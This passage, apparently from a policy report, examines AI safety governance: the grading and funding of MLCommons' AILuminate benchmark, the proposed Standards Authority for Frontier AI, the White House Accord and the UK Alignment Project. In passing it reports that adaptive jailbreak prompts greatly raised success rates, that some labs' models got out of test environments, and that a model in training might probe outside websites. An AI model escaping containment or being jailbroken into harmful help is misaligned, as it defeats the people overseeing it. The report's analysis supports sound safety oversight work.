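Suppose those two models give 240 and 300 unsafe answers to the 12,000 official prompts, or 2.0% and 2.5%. The reference score is 2.5%. A chatbot with 420 unsafe answers scores 3.5%, which is 1.4 times the reference score and earns a grade of Good.

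| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers unsafe | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | 13 to 150 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 151 to 449 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score | 450 to 899 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 900 or more |

Thirty more unsafe answers, or 0.25% of the total, would have lowered the grade to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues accept that a result's margin of error can span several grades. They argue that the judges' mistakes matter less than they seem to, because the same judges also assess the reference models.

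That is only partly right. If the judges wrongly failed 120 safe answers from each system, the true counts would be 300 for the chatbot and 180 for the reference, giving a ratio of 1.67 and a grade of Fair. Equal numbers of such errors push every ratio towards 1, so chatbots worse than the reference look better than they are, and better ones look worse.

The overall grade also counts every unsafe answer equally. Omitting a disclaimer from tax advice lowers it as much as explaining how to make a bomb. Separate grades for each hazard show the difference, but readers who look only at the overall grade will miss it.

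### The first grades and later versions

MLCommons graded more than a dozen models at the launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o got Good, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, also got Very Good. A small model can match a frontier model on this test because it measures whether a model declines harmful requests, not how much it knows. A chatbot that refused every request would get Excellent, a grade no model has yet received.

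The consortium chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first round because of public interest in them. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to be included. Unlike the four chosen companies, a smaller sponsor could therefore avoid a bad grade by declining.

French followed in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). That May, MLCommons (2025) released grades for more models and trial scores in Chinese. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed Chinese and Hindi as in development, two years after asking suppliers for prompts in both. Relying on volunteers and consensus may partly explain the delay, as may the difficulty of the work. Developers of a newer text-and-image version are adapting the hazard categories to each region and having native speakers check the prompts.

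A separate benchmark measures how much worse models behave when someone uses a jailbreak. For the draft version, 0.5, MLCommons used 1,200 prompts to test 39 text models against several types of attack, then compared the results with the models' ordinary scores. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that grades fell for 35 of the 39 models, six of them by two grades, and that none got better than Good under attack.

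The results page gives 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% as the boundaries between grades, which implies a reference score of about 15.4%. A model could therefore be graded Good even if the judges called more than a fifth of its answers unsafe. MLCommons reports that the judges passed unsafe answers at a rate of 17.1% and failed safe ones at a rate of 29.7%, and it advises against using the results for high-stakes decisions.

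MLCommons did not name the 39 models. It planned to identify them in version 1.0, due in early 2026, but in June its website still described the benchmark as a draft. Anonymity is reasonable while the judges make so many mistakes, but it means buyers cannot use the less flattering of the two tests to compare products.

### Members who build the test

Staff from several companies whose models MLCommons grades also helped build AILuminate. The author list includes people from Google, Google DeepMind and Meta, and gives Google as the employer of Peter Mattson, MLCommons' president. Anthropic and OpenAI are listed among the working group's contributors.

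An employee could improve their company's grade mainly by passing on secret prompts or by steering the group towards hazards that the company's model handles well. MLCommons makes leaks less likely by buying prompts from three outside suppliers and keeping the judges secret. Mixing competitors, academics and users in one open group makes steering harder, because Anthropic, for example, has reason to notice a rule that favours Google.

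Companies also may not train a chatbot to refuse the tested topics selectively, and the product they advertise must have the same safety features as the one MLCommons tested. MLCommons can publicly correct misleading claims and permanently ban an offending system. It relies partly on developers' own declarations, so it might not catch a company that cheats carefully.

MLCommons has been unusually open about such weaknesses. It published a list of ways its benchmark could mislead people, with the precautions it had and had not taken. At the launch, for example, it did not search the internet for leaked prompts or plant marked questions that would reveal whether a model had trained on the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes a general method for checking benchmarks that developed from this list.

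### The cost of new prompts

MLCommons reaches some commercial models through their developers' servers, so testing them sends secret prompts to the company being graded. It does not let developers run the official test on demand, and it keeps prompts in reserve that it can add to the official set to look for cheating. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of the old prompts but 6% of comparable new ones, it has probably learned the old ones.

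That protection lasts only while somebody pays for new prompts. The accounts do not show what MLCommons paid its suppliers, but if each prompt cost $20 to write and check, a new official set would cost $240,000 in one language and nearly $1 million in four languages, about an eighth of MLCommons' income in 2024.

Sponsors appear to cover much of the cost. Google, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm financed the initial safety work. Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* had announced that Google would help pay for a testing platform. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* says the safety benchmarks would not be possible without sponsors, asks for more money and mentions no fee for being tested.

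Members' dues may also help. ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* shows revenue rising from $4.1 million in 2023 to $7.8 million in 2024, more than twice what the FMF received in its 2025 financial year. Almost all of it is listed as service income and none as donations, so dues and sponsorship are probably mixed together. Spending rose by $5.3 million, from $2.9 million to $8.2 million, in the year MLCommons built AILuminate. That increase is a rough upper limit on what the benchmark cost that year, assuming other spending did not fall. MLCommons ended 2024 with a loss of about $350,000 and net assets of $4.6 million, so it could pay for several new sets of prompts but would need steady income to keep replacing them.

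Three of the five initial sponsors mainly make chips. They gain if businesses trust chatbots enough to buy more computing power, whichever developer's chatbot the businesses choose. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied expertise but were not among those five. Each test makes the test material less secret, and a fee per test would make developers pay for that loss. But a fee could also make MLCommons reluctant to upset regular customers, and a company expecting a poor grade could refuse to pay. Sponsorship avoids both problems as long as sponsors stay interested.

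### Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

Unlike MLCommons, its main partner, the AI Verify Foundation, was set up by a government. Singapore's communications ministry launched it in June 2023 to bring programmers and companies together to develop AI testing tools, according to TechNode Global's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023). The foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary wholly owned by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency.

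Companies then joined the body that the state had created. Adobe, for example, says in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* that it values the chance to work with government bodies such as IMDA. Membership again brings a private benefit, but here it is contact with officials rather than the right to publish speed results.

The foundation offers a free toolkit for checking AI systems against international principles. It also offers Project Moonshot, a set of tools for companies that build applications on AI models. Singapore's Economic Development Board reports that IMDA held a four-week public consultation on a guide to testing such applications. AILuminate had no public comment period, though MLCommons opened its working group to everyone. People who will not attend months of technical meetings may find it easier to influence a state body that asks for written comments.

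According to AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*, Mattson and the foundation's chair, Ong Chen Hui, agreed in May 2024 to develop common benchmarks. MLCommons contributes the working group, the commissioned prompts, the judges and the grading system. The foundation helped develop AILuminate, leads the Chinese-language testing and promotes the benchmark in Asia. It carried out the Chinese trial with the National University of Singapore, and the partners presented the results at a summit in 2025. Their announcements do not explain how they divide the cost.

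Under this arrangement, Singapore gets a test that American developers already recognise without building one from scratch, and MLCommons gets local experts and a government's help in persuading Asian companies to use the test. MLCommons has since copied the arrangement in India with NASSCOM, a technology industry trade association, so a state partner is useful but evidently not essential.

### What a broad membership adds and leaves out

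AILuminate covers subjects that a small group of frontier developers would probably not have put first. The FMF concentrates on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, while AILuminate also covers defamation, hate, suicide and bad legal advice, which a bank or a school choosing a chatbot may worry about more. MLCommons also supports work on bias, a subject that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer lists. MLCommons volunteers are writing pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, to see whether a model's answers reinforce stereotypes.

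A small group of developers would also struggle to agree on public grades for their competing products. MLCommons had already published such comparisons for hardware, and most of its members do not sell chatbots.

The benchmark is much weaker on severe risks. MLCommons describes it as a test for "general-purpose, low-risk chat applications". Weapons of mass destruction and high explosives make up one of its 12 categories, and the benchmark allows a chatbot to repeat common knowledge about them to a user who shows no malicious intent. It does not measure whether an answer would help somebody who already had a laboratory, as the Virology Capabilities Test and DualChem are meant to do for specialist knowledge. It also tests only one question and one answer at a time, so a patient attacker would do better than the grades suggest. In a trial that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM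 Eval adapted its prompts to each model's replies, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

Some of this restraint is sensible. A working group that anybody can join is a bad place to write questions about making a virus more dangerous, and a state institute can handle classified material that MLCommons cannot. But an open group can still rank safeguards against severe misuse. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. MLCommons could publish a similar ranking from its jailbreak work without revealing the prompts, once its judges are accurate enough to justify naming the models.

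## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: a plan for industry-funded self-regulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to write safety standards for the most capable models. They are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation that American stockbrokers have to join and fund. FINRA sets and enforces rules for its members under the oversight of a federal agency. An AI version could have a much larger budget than the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and more power over its members. But most of FINRA's power comes from the law, and the companies reportedly now intend to do without the federal agency.

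### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal in July 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Fable model went offline. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wanted a standards body that Washington would back and AI companies would fund. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development.

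Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The rules would cover all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

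The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted something stronger. In June he had argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Hassabis's plan would have put a private, government-backed body in charge of the tests.

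The government's role in the plan then shrank. The Treasury backed a version in which the body would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. But a draft executive order for a body with federal oversight did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

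The companies have confirmed very little about what they are doing instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 15 September it was working with the other two companies on a standards body that originated in Hassabis's proposal. But CNA's report of the same title (2026) describes the companies as only considering one.

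The other details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The name is tentative, and the working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. Stan, who had not verified the story, adds that later reports listed three tasks for the Authority: setting standards for (1) testing models before release and (2) reporting safety incidents, and (3) certifying outside auditors.

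By early December the companies had announced no launch, budget, board or membership terms. They had also not said whether independent experts would still hold most board seats, or how the Authority would divide work with the FMF. Hassabis's second stage, in which a model must pass the tests before release, cannot happen without the government, because a private body has no power to keep a product off the market.

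A serious testing body would cost its members far more than the FMF does. If the Authority spent about $86 million a year, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does, and its three founders split the cost equally, each would pay about $29 million. That is 57 times what each FMF member paid in 2025, assuming all six paid equal fees.

### Where FINRA gets its power

In 1938 Congress allowed securities dealers to form associations that would police their own members under the SEC's supervision. Joining was voluntary, but members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Olson later recommended this kind of private benefit as a remedy for free-riding. In 1983 Congress required almost every broker that deals with the public to join an association. FINRA took over the policing of members in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers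 (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms. It charges them according to their revenue, the number of brokers they employ and how much they trade, and its income exceeds $1 billion a year. To adopt a new rule, it files the text with the SEC, which invites public comments and then approves or rejects the rule. FINRA also inspects firms' records, and it can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

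In 2021, for example, FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including compensation to customers, for system outages, misleading information and other failures. Robinhood could not avoid the penalty by resigning, because a broker that leaves FINRA loses the right to deal with the public.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
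| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | No law requires it |
| Funding | Fees and other charges on members | Mostly from industry | Not public |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | Federal backing, with details unsettled | No government body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no American release without a pass | Not public |
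| Appeals outside the body | The SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not public |

A voluntary body could copy some of these powers by contract. Its members could agree to open their records and pay fines, and a court might enforce the agreement. But a company that expected a heavy fine or an unwelcome rule could resign and still sell its models. The members would therefore probably settle for rules that none of them strongly opposed.

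Hassabis expects prestige to be one reason developers take part, because submitting a model for testing would mark its maker as a leading company. That is plausible, but prestige is a weaker incentive for a company that expects to fail, unless large customers or insurers refuse to deal with developers that have not had their models tested.

Voluntary membership also brings back free-riding. If only three of the five developers in the earlier example join, they take into account 12 units of benefit between them and spend £12 million, or £4 million each. Each member is about £1.2 million better off than if all five had acted separately, while each of the two outsiders pays nothing and is about £5.2 million better off.

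Even a private regulator with legal authority needs government review of its most serious decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not wield that much government power without supervision. If Congress let a private AI body keep models off the market, developers would have a good case for similar review before a ban took effect.

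### Antitrust limits on agreeing when to release

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the three agreed not to release models until they met a common standard for refusing to help with biological weapons, the agreement might protect the public, but it would also affect when rival products go on sale. If one company could release its next model in March and the other two in June, a standard that took until June to meet would protect the slower two from competition.

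Safety is not a complete defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so anyone who thought it too dangerous in a particular trade should ask Congress for an exception.

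The legal risk is much smaller if the companies only design and run a test together. Each company can then decide alone, based on its own score, whether to release its model. This also weakens the arrangement, because a company under pressure from a rival's launch can decide that its score is good enough.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm to competition rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing also face lower damages. Antitrust damages are normally three times the harm caused, so a rival that lost $100 million would receive $300 million. If the partners had given notice, the rival would receive $100 million, plus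 interest and legal costs.

The act covers joint testing and the exchange of research results. It does not cover agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their own products. So the Authority's tests could qualify for protection, but a joint decision to hold back a model could not.

A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards bodies, including when they check products against their standards. But the amendment protects only the body, so companies that take part can still face triple damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, reach decisions by consensus and give people a fair hearing and a way to appeal. An organisation controlled by three leading developers might not qualify.

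Companies have used product standards against rivals before. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a standards association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic pipes in its widely used safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that this could break antitrust law, even though the association's voting rules allowed it.

FINRA faces much less antitrust risk because courts have often held that securities law takes priority where Congress has told the SEC to supervise a practice. If the companies set up the Authority without government oversight, they lose both political support and the best argument for letting competitors make joint decisions. Informal encouragement from the White House cannot fix this. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, although they claimed that federal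 officials had known and approved.

In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He said this might look like "moat digging", or protecting their own position. His suspicion is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to limit the waiver carefully as to refuse it. Congress could allow joint limits on releases only for specified dangers, require an agency to approve each limit, and make the limits expire unless the agency renews them.

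The companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would reassure them somewhat, but it would not stop competitors, customers or state governments from suing. In September, Elon Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. That would be harder to defend legally, because it would give each company an early look at its rivals' products.

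### The dispute over who writes the rules

Two days before OpenAI's statement, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez and the three companies are all interested parties, since Cohere competes with them to sell models.

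Cost is one reason for smaller companies to worry. Suppose it costs $10 million to prepare a model for the Authority's tests. That is 0.1% of sales for a developer with annual sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $100 million. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would help a small company only until it built a frontier model, which is also when it would become a serious competitor to the founders. The Authority could avoid much of this problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue, as FINRA partly does, and using the money to cover smaller companies' costs.

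A newcomer would also have to show its unreleased model to a body that its largest rivals fund. If the founders' employees ran the tests or sat on the review panels, they could learn what the newcomer planned to sell a month before its customers did. The independent board majority in the July proposal would partly address this problem, so it matters whether the September plan keeps that majority. The Authority would also need its own staff and a ban on passing results to members.

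The history of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, gives some support to the charge of a cartel. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market the NASD ran, almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. Dealers profit from the gap between the price at which they buy and the slightly higher price at which they sell. Avoiding odd eighths kept that gap at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents, at investors' expense.

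In 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 Nasdaq dealers, and the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its members. The NASD had to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Although the NASD had a federal supervisor and legal powers throughout, outsiders discovered the dealers' conduct only because they could study the prices. If the Authority kept its test results private, outside researchers would have no comparable data.

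State supervision can fail too. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but failed to uncover it before it collapsed in 2008. State supervision of AI also risks political interference, which the American testing centre has already experienced. Stavros Gadinis argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) that AI companies need independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Critics of Hassabis's July version similarly worried that it would leave the government with the power to turn a model off. But a body independent of the White House could still depend on the companies. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

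The industry's case for the Authority starts with pay. Hassabis wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract world-class technical staff and provide enough computing power. Government pay does make it harder to hire such staff, but AISI's recruitment suggests that a state body can compete if its government spends enough.

The argument about computing power is more convincing for experiments with thousands of agents working together, or for tests that the Authority has to repeat whenever a developer updates a model, than for ordinary tests. Even AISI's simulated attack on a company network is cheap to run. Developers could also lend their computers to any tester, public or private. Both arguments support making the industry pay, which a government could also do with a levy, but neither is a reason to let the industry choose the board.

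Speed is the best argument for a private body, at least in the United States, where the administration could not agree on its own executive order. The three companies could hire staff and publish a first test without waiting for Congress. They could also change a test within weeks when newer models make it obsolete, whereas every new FINRA rule has to go through the SEC. This advantage is still theoretical, because Hassabis wanted a working body by the end of 2026 and the companies had not announced one by the first week of December.

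Speed would not help with developers that refuse to take part. Hassabis wants the standards to cover Chinese models but has not explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit them. The Authority could download and test those with open weights, as AISI does, but it could not delay their release. Other governments may also object to American companies writing the rules. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

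### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's story, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the FMF, did not sign.

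The signatories agreed to four layers of control within each company. If a model in training starts probing a stranger's website, for example, the first layer, monitoring, should detect it. The second, an internal team, checks that the monitoring worked and that somebody fixed the problem. The third, an outside auditor or evaluator, independently assesses whether such controls work as intended. The fourth, an independent committee of the company's board, receives everyone's reports and must make sure that managers act on them.

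This is a sensible way to organise a company, and banks and other large businesses use similar arrangements. But most of it is not shared safety work, because each company pays to check its own products and the reports go to its own board. None of the four commitments involves publishing anything. Other developers would benefit mainly from the companies' further promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings raise the same antitrust questions as the Authority.

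According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties, puts no agency in charge of checking compliance, and does not specify what an auditor must test. The text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes it at length.

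There may be one indirect means of enforcement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, mentions the suggestion that the FTC, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers, could punish a company that breaks its public promises. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the Accord's word for them. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain day is much easier to check.

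The companies accepted such dates at a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. Reuters quotes the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the sixth company and sets out the following timetable.

| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
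| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the Accord nonbinding but said the meeting added "heft" to it. The dates make failure easier to see. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists and members of Congress can ask why. The board review is a softer commitment, because a company that only aims to hold a meeting has not broken its word if the meeting is late.

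Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will check. This lets an auditor advise on the standards, but an auditor who helps write a company's rules may be less willing to find fault with them later. The statement also leaves unclear whether all six companies will share one set of standards. If each writes its own, an auditor could approve two companies whose controls differ greatly in strength.

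Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees this freedom as an advantage because it avoids the delays and rigidity of government licensing. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor calls for rules for the profession and argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Careful auditors would profit from such rules, but the argument is sound. A company that wants quick approval has an incentive to hire the cheapest firm that will give it, and the Accord sets no minimum qualification for auditors.

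The Authority could supply that minimum if it certifies auditors, as the September reports suggest. But it is unlikely to be ready before the companies hire their auditors, and those companies would fund the body that decides who is fit to audit them. An independent board could make this acceptable, as could a rule that the Authority, not the company, assigns the auditor to each job.

The government has its own conflict of interest. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the FTC chair, Ferguson, head the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC would therefore have to decide whether to sue companies over an accord that Ferguson helps to oversee, and whether their meetings break antitrust law. He may be well informed about both questions, but companies that depend on his goodwill have a reason to please the White House in other matters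 too.

The force started work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has no legal power to carry out that threat itself. If the 120-day period began when the force adopted its charter in mid-October, it ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines.

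## The Alignment Project: a state-run research fund with company and charity money

Governments, companies and philanthropies jointly fund the Alignment Project, which AISI runs. It pays outside researchers to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Any developer might use this work. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each company pays for checks on its own models.

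The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, another £12 million brought the total to £27 million in February 2026, when AISI also named the first 60 projects. The total has probably not grown since then, as the project's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, still listed just over £27 million in August. Some people who ran the project have called it a £30 million fund, but they may have rounded up.

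### Sixteen backers and two published amounts

| Backer | Contribution | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Money for grants | $7.5m (about £5.6m) |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5m |
| Anthropic | Computing resources | Not given |
| Microsoft | Funding | Not given |
| AISI and two British research funders, UKRI and ARIA | Public money, and AISI's staff time | Not given |
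| Two Canadian bodies and one Australian | Not specified | Not given |
| Schmidt Sciences and five other philanthropies and investors | Not specified, though one helps to administer OpenAI's grant | Not given |

The AWS figure comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the OpenAI figure from OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions Anthropic's computing resources.

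It is unclear whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits. If it does, AWS and OpenAI together supplied up to 39% of the total. If not, OpenAI alone supplied 21%. The British government's own share is also unknown, which is a more serious gap because without that figure nobody can work out how much taxpayers paid for each pound of company money.

Credits are less useful to a researcher than cash because they cannot pay a salary. The project offers cloud credits, which are prepaid time on the donor's computers, and API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models over the internet. API credits also do not let a researcher look inside a model or test one before release.

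Private investors may support start-ups working on alignment by buying a stake in them, while universities and non-profits receive grants and give up no ownership.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI invited proposals from universities, non-profits, companies and independent teams anywhere in the world. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how people can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how they can design a system that does not try.

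Applicants first sent in a short outline. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for the outline: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver the work. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and gave each a "research sponsor", an expert who spent several weeks helping to improve the plan and the budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

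About one applicant in 13 got a grant, and the winning projects are in eight countries. The research sponsors removed about 700 proposals in the first review, and the independent panel and the board then turned down 41 more. AISI's timetable allowed one week for the first review, or more than 100 outlines a day. AISI named its winners a little over five months after the deadline, which is still an advantage over the AI Safety Fund, whose applicants waited about a year for a decision.

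Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI funds them directly. The grant covers all eligible costs, so universities do not have to find matching money.

The terms are harder on small teams. Under its standard grant agreement, AISI's parent department, DSIT, requires monthly reports and pays only after the recipient has spent the money. The agreement also allows a grant to be terminated at 30 working days' notice, even if the recipient is not at fault. A university can cover a researcher's salary while it waits for payment, but a two-person non-profit may struggle to. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

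Researchers keep the rights to what they produce, and the project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and the funder, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. AISI could have required every backer to accept publication by default, with exceptions only for dangerous material, such as work that could help an attacker.

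### A cautious scientist and a predictable optimiser

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system called Scientist AI. As part of the project, LawZero wants the system to keep track of where a statement came from and how trustworthy the source is. If a seller's web page claims that a pill cures cancer, an ordinary model may absorb the claim as a fact, but Scientist AI is meant to learn only that the seller made it. This might also keep the system from picking up bad habits, such as deceiving people, from human writing.

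The other part divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own aims, as possible. The project should help show whether a system built this way reasons well enough to be useful.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides the direction of the research. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisory board is separate from the selection board. But AISI does not mention the overlap in its announcement, and it could easily have added a sentence on how it had handled the matter.

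Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford received a grant to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Training is a little like rolling a ball over hilly ground where lower ground means fewer errors. With today's optimisers, the ball slows down and settles in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. This matters because two models can make equally few errors in training and still behave differently afterwards.

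Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, keeps the ball moving without losing energy. The researchers can calculate how likely the ball is to be in each part of the landscape. They hope to use this to steer training towards valleys where the model has learned what its trainers meant, and away from simpler solutions that only look right. They will test the method on larger models and check whether changing one part of a model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Developers would want faster training and better performance even if their models became no safer, which illustrates how hard it is to separate safety from capability.

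In August 2026, the Alignment Project's home page listed no findings from any of its 60 projects. It was too early to judge grants that can last two years, though the shortest should have been finishing by then. Every recipient must submit a final report. If AISI published those reports, other researchers could also learn from the projects that failed.

### Did public money attract company money?

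At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 more. OpenAI says its money allowed more of the already vetted projects to be funded and did not affect how AISI chose them. Because AISI had already found and assessed the proposals, which is slow work, OpenAI could support outside research without building a grants department.

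OpenAI also says that companies have no advantage in many kinds of research, especially theory that does not fit their own plans but might matter if today's methods stop working. If so, the grant probably did not replace work inside OpenAI, but it could still have replaced grants OpenAI would have made to similar researchers. Testing this would require data on OpenAI's spending on outside safety research for several years before and after February 2026.

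Company money may also have replaced public money. If the department had planned to contribute more but cut back when OpenAI joined, the researchers gained less than £5.6 million. Comparing the department's planned contribution before and after OpenAI joined would help show whether this happened.

AISI could run a better test by asking the 41 shortlisted applicants it rejected whether they carried out their projects anyway. They came close to winning, so their answers would be a reasonable guide to what the 60 winners would have done without a grant. If most of the 41 found money elsewhere, the fund has mainly replaced other funding, but if most gave up, it has paid for research that would not otherwise have happened.

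AISI has shown some concern about this. Through its separate Challenge Fund, it asks for research that would not otherwise take place, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project has no such criterion, though applicants had to explain why they needed the money and declare any funding from other sources.

### What a developer gets for £5.6 million

Suppose a developer has £5.6 million to give, as OpenAI did, and each £450,000 project is worth £200,000 to it (the £200,000 is invented). Alone, it can pay for 12 projects, which are worth £2.4 million to it, so it loses money. If it puts the same £5.6 million into the pool, it benefits from 60 projects, which are worth £12 million to it. Other backers give £3.80 for every pound it gives.

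The developer would still be £3.2 million better off staying out, because the other 48 projects would go ahead without it. It would get £9.6 million of benefit from them without paying anything, compared with £6.4 million after its payment if it joined.

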